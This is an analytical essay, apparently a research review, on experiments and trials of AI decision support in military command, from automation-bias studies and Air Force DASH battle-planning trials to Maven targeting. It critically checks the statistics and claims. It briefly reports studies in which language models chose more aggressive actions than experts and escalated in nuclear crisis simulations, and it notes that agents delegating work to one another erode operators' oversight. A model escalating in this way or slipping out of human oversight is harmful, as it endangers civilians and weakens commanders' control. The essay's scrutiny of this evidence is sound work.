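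A higher average doesn't prove that anyone did better with the model than both the model alone and their own unaided play, because strong players might have ignored the model while weak ones copied it. Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the model, but they could calculate the minimum share of players who beat both. Suppose 70 percent of players with the model exceed some score that the model alone does not reach, and only 30 percent of players without it do. Even if all of that 30 percent would also succeed with the model, at least 40 percent of players must have succeeded because of the combination. In the actual results, the minimum was between 30 and 60 percent, depending on the game.

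Players helped most when the model had the situation wrong. It sometimes treated a lost order as still on its way, and players intervened. A supply officer could do the same when software still lists a convoy as incoming a day after it was due. Players also saw the results of their decisions in every period, which fits Berger and colleagues' argument, though the experiment did not test feedback separately.

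Periodic guidance did no better than leaving the model alone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the proposal that a commander should set the limits and let machines run the decision cycle. One classroom game about stock cannot refute that proposal, but it suggests that people help by looking at individual decisions, which the commander would no longer do.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

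Military experiments are fewer and narrower. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that little evidence supports the common assumption that software which labels objects on a soldier's screen will reduce mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They began with five untimed practice rounds and received immediate feedback on whether they were right.

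Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. After they answered, a "team member" offered an opinion in eight of the nine conditions, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

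People who knew least about AI changed their answer in about 20 percent of the rounds with AI advice. The share rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little familiarity leads people to trust AI too much and greater familiarity corrects it. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

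Horowitz and Kahn also checked whether participants who had done badly in practice corrected a mistake or introduced one when they changed their minds. About half the changes were corrections among those who knew least about AI, and nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. This is better evidence that familiarity with AI helps people judge advice than how often they changed their minds, because it shows whether the changes were right.

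The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice in the experiment was right. Because there were two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. The descriptions of the advisers gave no hint of this, and the one with "extensive testing" was no more accurate than the one still in training. A participant who ignored all the advice would have done no worse on average. The experiment can therefore show how readily people defer to advice, but not whether a person and a useful AI do better together than either does alone.

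Horowitz and Kahn expected the public to be a fair substitute for the junior personnel who do such work, because they saw no reason for the two groups to differ. A repeat of the experiment with future officers produced different results.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared these cadets with the 702 participants in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

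When the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, where participants could see enough to check it, cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public sample. Both estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The likely ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

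Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 percent of cases and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. That conclusion does not hold up when one works through the counts:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 | 143 |
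| Did not change after right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 | 718 |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts appear to include every easy round with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds should have included it. The table lists 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the table lists 1,592. Counting only contradictions would give about half as many rounds, because the AI's advice was right at random half the time and so would have contradicted about half the first answers, however good the participants were.

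A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the AI's advice. Someone who got every aircraft right and never changed an answer would be scored as showing "algorithm aversion" in about 50 percent of rounds, the highest figure possible.

The practice scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. The AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of those 258 were already right. That would leave only about 30 of the 229 supposed rejections in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite good advice. The true number is probably higher, because practice had no time limit and used clear pictures. Only the participants' first answers could settle it, so for now the 44 percent figure is not evidence that cadets distrust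 AI.

The result on automation bias holds under the same check. The table gives the cadets' rate as 3.9 percent, which is 20 errors in all 516 rounds. Only about 258 of those rounds had wrong advice, and the rate for them is about 8 percent, close to the 8.3 percent from the statistical model. The public made 143 errors in about 796 such rounds, or 18 percent, which also matches the model.

### Why the cadets did better

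The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so the cadets had had far more chances to see a confident AI make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but the second is an assumption, and it is least plausible for university-educated people under 26. The researchers themselves attribute part of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI to the intervening years. Surveying a new public sample would remove the doubt fairly cheaply.

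The public scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to accept advice from a source said to have been extensively tested, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may be awareness that they could not do the task. The cadets scored 77 percent and had more reason to trust their own judgment. A difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

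Cadets followed wrong advice less often, even though they had more opportunities to be misled. Wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, because otherwise it agrees with the mistake they have already made, and the cadets' first answers were right more often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the result, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets all took one course at one academy, while the public came from nine countries. Researchers would have to test cadets before and after instruction, or give the instruction to only some of them, to separate the effect of training from that of selection.

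Cadets paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Paying attention to testing is a good habit for an officer, provided that the claims about it are true. In the experiment, the adviser's description gave no indication of its accuracy, and a supplier's claims might not either.

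The experiment also covers only errors of commission. Its design gave participants no chance to miss something because the AI had failed to raise an alarm.

### What soldiers approve and what they say they trust

A study closer to real targeting found soldiers more reluctant to rely on AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of software used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

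*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes the main result of a study that Yahli Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

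The cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers much alike. The stakes may explain the difference, since misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody, while the Israeli participants had to consider civilian deaths. The Israeli participants preferred human sources, but whether they rejected advice they should have followed depends on whether the software was at least as reliable as the officers and whether the strikes were justified. Greater willingness to strike after an explanation is not necessarily an improvement. The abstract reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but Berger and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether the decisions also became more accurate.

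Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more senior officers, students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of an imaginary product to estimate the effect of each one. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. After each description, officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

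Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest number lowered it by 0.31 compared with a description in which at most two civilians died. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 over the lowest, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Whether China or an American ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

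So these officers did not want AI unconditionally, and they distinguished between uses. One wrote that they would want a strike system without an accountable human to be more than 95 percent accurate. Even at that accuracy, most of the system's flags can be false alarms when real targets are rare, so an officer with sensible principles about AI can still misread the accuracy figure on which those principles depend.

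Lushenko measured what officers said about their trust, not what they did with a machine's advice or whether they were right. He notes that the survey lacked the stress and lost sleep of a crisis, and that some of the random combinations it described were unrealistic. The descriptions also gave casualties and contribution to the mission as known results, but a commander has to decide how far to trust a system before she knows them. Although Lushenko's subject is strategic decision-making, the officers rated a technology in use on a battlefield. He argues that their attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, but leaves testing this to later research.

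### From seconds to command

The aircraft task is fairly similar to one part of a commander's work. A commander with ninety seconds to decide whether to approve a target also sees a picture and a recommendation, and has little time to check either. The cadets' results give some reason to hope that a trained officer in that position will not automatically accept the machine's recommendation.

The 8.3 percent should not be used as an error rate for real software. Half the AI's advice in the experiment was wrong, so participants who looked carefully would keep finding mistakes. If a fielded system were wrong in 2 percent of its recommendations, the chance of meeting at least one error in ten rounds would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. An officer could approve dozens of good recommendations before a bad one arrived, and people check less carefully when a machine seldom fails.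 Testing at that realistic error rate would require a much larger experiment, with about 5,000 rounds to observe 100 wrong recommendations. Participants would also need to work with the system long enough to get used to it.

Most command decisions take longer and involve other people, but none of the military experiments here tested a staff. A commander choosing between two plans for holding the river can question her intelligence officer, send a drone for another look or ask the staff for a third plan. A colleague may catch an error she would have accepted alone, or the whole staff may defer to the software because nobody wants to be the one who delays the order.

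Planning also differs from choosing between "friend" and "enemy" because it is open-ended. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner working alone when they chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), but somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, though the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. Drafting a course of action looks more like creating than choosing, which is a modest reason to expect more from AI in planning than in approving targets. But a plan can't be checked against a known correct answer, so anyone who wants to compare officers' plans with a machine's must first decide who will grade them and by what standard.

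## Staff trials and wargames comparing AI plans with officers' plans

The US Air Force has compared officers' plans with machine-generated ones in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants were air battle managers and their crews, who follow a battle from a control centre and decide which aircraft or weapon should deal with each problem. In each two-week trial, held in Las Vegas, programmers wrote software to help with one step of this work and tested it with the crews in a simulated battle.

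The steps come from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). The three trials of 2025 each covered one of the 13:

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide what could be done about a unit or object, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it | Choose the best weapon for a target | Build a full course of action, with supporting aircraft, refuelling and jamming |
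| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military |
| Crews | American, Canadian | American | American, Canadian, British |
| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster with software | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Reported quality | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's | Best system 97% viable, people 48% |

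Nearly all the public figures come from press releases and interviews with the officers in charge. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the crews, but the public accounts leave out who graded the plans, what made a plan "viable", and whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

### The same crews, before and after

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that includes the trial centre. Crews first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh of its earlier level. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

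This design tests for augmentation. Its weakness is that every crew worked without the software first. By the second battle, the crews had practised on a similar scenario and spent days explaining their work to the programmers. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effects of practice and the tool. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold change, though probably not all of it.

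The programmers also adjusted their tools to suit the people who would test them, so crews who had no part in the design might gain less from using them.

### Six thousand answers to twenty problems

The reported speed of the machines in DASH 2 depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the trials, said that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By that account the software was about 120 times faster overall, or 400 times faster per plan, the figure that Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated. The larger numbers measure how quickly software writes plans, from which a battle manager still has to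 choose.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem from each company. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one company's solutions to a single problem, and almost 17 hours for all twenty problems. In one hour, the manager could review 18 solutions per problem.

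The software therefore has to filter. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes runs, watched by its reporter, in which the software gave crews a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. A battle manager who reads only the first 18 of 300 entries lets the software rule out the other 282, so a trial has to test the ranking as well as the plans.

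Accuracy "on a par" with people also has different consequences when the list is thirty times as long. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. If people were equally accurate and listed ten options, seven would be valid and three invalid. Software that listed 300 would produce 210 valid options and 90 invalid ones. The best of the 210 may well be better than the best of the seven, but it would need to appear near the top of the list to be useful. Ohlund estimated after the trial that a single correction would have raised the company's figure to more than 90 percent.

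Ranking makes some of the errors worse. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of software that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. If 30 percent of options were bad and the errors were independent, the chance that the top five were all bad would be 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2 percent. But cloud affects every infrared weapon. Software that ignores cloud and prefers infrared weapons could fill the first five places with them, while a radar-guided weapon that would work is ranked 40th. The stated reasons would not help much, because the battle manager would have to notice that none of them mentioned the weather.

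Claude blamed the short preparation time, which left no room for "checks and balances", and expected later versions to take such factors into account. He also said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow at first so that operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like.

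The main attraction of the tools is that they suggest options officers might not consider. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, said the software made him think of satellites and ships where he would normally have thought of aircraft. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software helped him most with options he did not know well, which were also the ones he was least able to check.

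In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that a person in the loop helps to create the decision, while a person on the loop makes "some final decisions" after the computer has sorted and prioritised everything. Under the usual definitions both people are in the loop, but Ohlund rightly recognises that the second decides much less.

### Ninety-seven percent against forty-eight

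Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Ohlund as saying that the "best in machine-class solutions" in DASH 3 were 97 percent viable and tactically valid. People's plans were viable 48 percent of the time.

The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent seems to describe the crews in general. The highest of several scores can overstate how good a tool is, because it may partly reflect luck. If seven tools each produced a viable plan 80 percent of the time and graders assessed 20 plans from each, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one tool scored 95 percent or more. Luck could hardly turn a true 48 percent into 97, so the best tool very probably did beat the crews. But a headquarters that bought one of the other six might get a much lower share of viable plans, and the Air Force's account does not give their scores.

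Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile performance, and people forgot or misremembered some of the material under pressure. The experiment therefore shows how tired specialists do on unfamiliar problems, which they would also face in war, but not how they would do at their own jobs.

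The company behind the best tool had also prepared its data by hand. Its programmers had standardized the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes this work. In a long campaign, hours of preparation may be worthwhile because the software can reuse the results for every plan. But if the enemy fields a new missile, the commander needs to know how soon the software can plan against it.

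The published results also don't compare a person working with the best tool to the tool alone, which would be the most useful comparison. DASH 1 and 2 compared people alone with people using software, and DASH 3 compared people with machines. The published figures therefore cannot show synergy, and controlled experiments give little reason to assume it.

The reviewer's job would be demanding because about 97 of every 100 plans are good and only 3 are bad. If wrongly approving a plan and wrongly rejecting one are equally harmful, the review helps only if the reviewer is more than 97 / 3, or about 32, times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. If approving a bad plan is nine times as harmful, that ratio must exceed about 3.6. A crew that produces viable plans half the time may still be good at recognising bad ones, but nobody can assume that it is. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant,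 said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that her trust grew as she used them. The trial should have recorded whether she could identify the parts that needed changing.

Ohlund also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations during the experiment". Henley's article defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would probably include some of the best tool's unworkable plans, so Ohlund presumably meant invented facts, such as a missile that does not exist. In the DASH 2 error that Claude described, the weapon and the target were real, but the software had left out the cloud. A trial without invented facts can still produce many plans with this kind of mistake.

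DASH 3 was also poorly suited to finding such mistakes. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. A closed airfield is much easier to account for than a cloud that blinds one type of sensor. Finding no hallucinations is also weaker evidence than it seems unless one knows how many plans the team checked. If a team carefully checks 100 plans and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

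Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the steps from all three trials in an experiment called MASH. One company's software recommended what to do about a target, another's chose the weapon, and a third's built the plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier but completed five or six with the software.

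Errors can accumulate when tools are linked in sequence. If three steps are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and no later step corrects them, the chain is right 73 percent of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>). With 13 steps, each 97 percent accurate, the figure would be 67 percent (0.97<sup>13</sup>). A battle manager who checks only the final plan will find it harder to tell which step went wrong.

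The Air Force had published no accuracy figures when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). He said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. The airmen and Space Force members in MASH both used and evaluated the tools, with the developers sitting behind them. This arrangement helps them find faults quickly, but it is a poor way to grade the tools because the evaluators are partly judging their own suggestions.

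In another DASH in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate plans, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Researchers compared runs with and without the companies' software and studied the crews' mental workload. Henley reports in the same article that the software freed some of the operators' attention, but gives no figures for the quality of their decisions. Ohlund wants future trials to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to a commander's work, but their solutions would be much harder to mark as viable or not.

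### What happened in the staff-college games

The Army War College has used AI in games about larger decisions. The article by Wilcox and Metcalf opens with a fictional scene in which an AI system called ARGUS recommends, with 98.7 percent confidence, that an exhausted lieutenant colonel open fire over the Baltic. The scene illustrates how a run of correct warnings could lead an officer to trust a wrong one, but it is not evidence that this happens.

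Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence comes from two games in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the first game, a team of staff officers planned an operation in the Pacific. The organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, but the officers asked it for a plan as soon as they were allowed to. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The officers discovered the problem half an hour into play, and one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

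This is a clear example of automation bias. It also suggests that making people wait before they consult the software may not be enough, and that they may have to write down their own plan to compare with the machine's. But it is a single game, and no second team played the same problem without AI. Officers also become attached to flawed plans they wrote themselves.

In the other game, student strategists recommended an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention, so the lead facilitator had to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to a possibility for which it has no precedent. The game does not establish this, because the students missed Taiwan too. It shows only that the software once failed to fill a gap in the group's thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

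### Experts and language models in a crisis

The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first one. In a larger 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models. The models chose significantly more aggressive actions, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Rewording the scenario also changed the models' answers considerably, but changing the description of the opponent made no meaningful difference. A staff that uses such a model to play the enemy may therefore see similar behavior whichever enemy general it describes.

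*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises a different simulation, run by Payne, in which newer models led opposing nuclear states over several turns. The norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, and threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure the models reduced their violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew.

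Only the study by Lamparth and colleagues compares models with experts, and its models are now old. Payne's simulation is more recent but cannot show that human leaders would have behaved better in the same game. An aggressive choice is also not necessarily wrong, since nobody knows how either crisis would have ended. For a commander, the sensitivity to wording may be the more practical finding. She should want to know whether the recommended response changes when her staff describes the river crossing as an "invasion" in one prompt and an "incursion" in another, which they can test in a few minutes.

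### Grading a plan that has no right answer

Early research avoided the grading problem by testing plans in a computer game. COA-GPT, a 2024 prototype from US Army researchers that Gallitelli uses as a case study, used a language model to draft courses of action. The researchers tested these in a military version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Playing out a plan in a game produces a result, which the Air Force's graders did not have. But a plan can win by exploiting the game's rules, and a game without civilians cannot penalise a plan that would kill them in reality. COA-GPT's performance is also not a guide to current systems, because the language models of 2024 are too old.

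A newer method is to list everything a competent staff should notice and check each point. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for the resulting briefs. The documents were incomplete and some figures conflicted, as they would in a headquarters. Twenty language models then wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words.

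The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, success depended heavily on where the answer lay:

| Kind of requirement | Share met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58.1% |
| Assembled from several documents | 49.0% |
| Inferred, because no document states it | 33.4% |

The models were good at repeating limits on the mission, meeting 72 percent of those requirements, but they met only 31 percent of the requirements on what the commander still needed to find out and 38 percent of those on the decisions ahead. In the river example, such a brief would probably include the ban on firing on the town, but it might well omit the commander's 3 a.m. deadline for deciding whether to move her reserve.

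About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. The missing cloud in DASH 2 was a similar failure. An officer who checks a brief only for false sentences will miss most of what is wrong with it. To find the omissions, officers have to make their own list of what the brief should contain, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

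MA-Bench also penalises specific wrong moves, such as presenting a moderately confident judgement as a fact. Each requirement carries a weight of 9, 5 or 2, each wrong move costs 9 or 5, and the score is:

(weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) / total weight of requirements

Suppose one requirement is worth 9 points and three others are worth 5 each, for a total of 24. A brief that meets the first and one of the others earns 14 points, or 0.58. If it also loses 9 points for a wrong move, its score falls to 0.21. Every model averaged between three and five wrong moves per brief, about two of them in the more serious class. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest but ranked fifth for coverage, so a headquarters' choice of model might depend on whether it is more concerned about wrong moves or missed requirements. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence,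 a problem a staff would also want to discover before a war.

No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the 62 percent does not show that software plans worse than people. People might also do badly, because covering about 126 items per crisis within 3,000 words leaves some 24 words for each. The experts often disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model did the grading, and adding it to the panel of four planners left the agreement almost unchanged at 0.41. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mostly work for Scale AI, the company behind Donovan, but they have released the documents, requirements and graded briefs, so others can check them.

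The planners disagreed, so if a single officer decided which plans were viable in DASH 3, another officer might have arrived at quite different percentages.

### What a sound trial would measure

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". Richard, Frase and colleagues ask what such testing could establish in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). An agentic system pursues a goal through many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may remember earlier work. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also describes the software in DASH 1 as agentic.

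Richard and colleagues divide the case for fielding a system into a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For DASH 3, the claim might be that the software gives commanders workable plans in war. The evidence is that 97 percent of one tool's plans were viable in the Las Vegas trial. To connect the two, testers would have to explain why the result should hold with classified data, damaged networks and an enemy trying to deceive the software. After reviewing 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that this connecting argument is the weak part of the case for agentic systems, because the system in the field may differ from the one testers examined.

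They think narrower claims are still possible. A tester might show that a tool chooses suitable weapons for a stated set of targets in stated weather, and that it cannot propose anything outside its built-in limits. The tester should also examine how the tool reached its answer, since a correct recommendation may rest on an outdated source.

Testers should also run each problem many times to see whether a tool fails at random or consistently on certain problems, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose two tools both produce viable plans 90 percent of the time over 20 problems. One fails at random in a tenth of its runs on every problem. The other always succeeds on 18 problems and always fails on the two that involve cloud. A crew can learn to distrust the second tool when there is cloud, but can't predict when the first will fail.

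These ideas suggest a DASH trial with three groups: crews alone, software alone, and crews with the software. Organisers would assign problems to the groups at random, and graders would mark the plans without knowing who or what had produced them. The organisers would publish the results of every tool and count the time spent preparing data. They would also include known errors, such as choosing a weapon that cannot see through cloud for a target under cloud, to see how many the crews catch. They would score the plan the crew chose, since the other 299 would not affect the battle.

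If a tool is right 97 percent of the time and a crew and tool together are right 90 percent of the time, such a trial would need about 190 separate problems for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 are no substitute, because they were all for the same 20 or so problems.

Richard and colleagues list human-machine teaming among eight things to test, along with robustness, security and stable behaviour. They warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight, because agents that delegate work to one another leave people less time to intervene and less understanding of what the system is doing. But they leave testing supervision to later research. It requires experiments with people, and operators can learn how far to trust a system only if its performance is reasonably stable.

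They also argue that testing has to continue after a system enters service. An agent that has accumulated a month of memories may behave differently from the one that passed the test, even if nobody has updated it. Permission to use it should therefore expire unless new evidence supports renewing it. The Pentagon now has fewer people to gather that evidence. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office by about half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

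## Observation of AI systems in use in war

Maven went into large-scale use against Iran in 2026 without a published trial of the kind just described. Outsiders know about it through official statements, company demonstrations, interviews, and one study of an army corps in training. These sources include plenty of information about speed but almost none about mistakes.

### What Maven combines and who approves

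The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software that grew out of the project. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it to draw on 179 data sources. Such sources can include drone video, satellite radar and intercepted signals, which the software shows on one map.

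Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Someone then selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, users can watch the result on the same screen. Users can now also use language models to query the data in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

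RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* adds collateral damage estimation and post-strike assessment to the tasks that AI may assist with. One platform can therefore influence what a commander attacks, how much harm she expects and whether she thinks the attack worked. RUSI says it is unclear how closely people oversaw these functions in Iran.

Without software, the information that military forces collect often goes unexamined. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces left much of their information "on the floor" for lack of analysts. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

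CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of judgement, because people validate the labels. However, CSIS gives no error data, and experiments with human reviewers show that validation can fail.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took ten hours of work included 18 minutes of analysis. Software that gathered all the data instantly would make the process 33 times as fast but leave the 18 minutes unchanged. Unless a claim of going from hours to seconds covers only one step, it implies that the analysis is shortened too, which could cause problems.

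### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers find, check, rank and assign targets, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. By Probasco's account, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely seen as the most efficient in American history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

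Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes from detection to firing, or something else. The passage also gives no error rate or source. Her team watched one exercise in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system. The study covers how the corps got its software built and deliberately omits the details of how the software is used.

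The head counts may not cover the same work. If the 2003 count of 2,000 includes everyone who collected and processed imagery and the count of 20 does not, part of the hundredfold difference comes from how people were counted. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The exercises also used practice targets, which don't hide among civilians as real targets can.

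Later accounts have made the claim stronger. Newcastle University (2026) published an account that describes AI as "reducing a team of 2,000 to just 20", although no such reduction took place. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, now writes that the work "had required" 2,000 people in 2003.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen, but Probasco does not report whether they did. At that rate, twenty people each deciding alone would have 72 seconds per decision.

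She also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These findings have attracted less attention but are more useful to a commander. The operators' behavior is the opposite of automation bias. The setting helps to explain it, because the corps ran regular exercises that soon exposed failures, and the people who could fix them were present.

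### A target every 86 seconds

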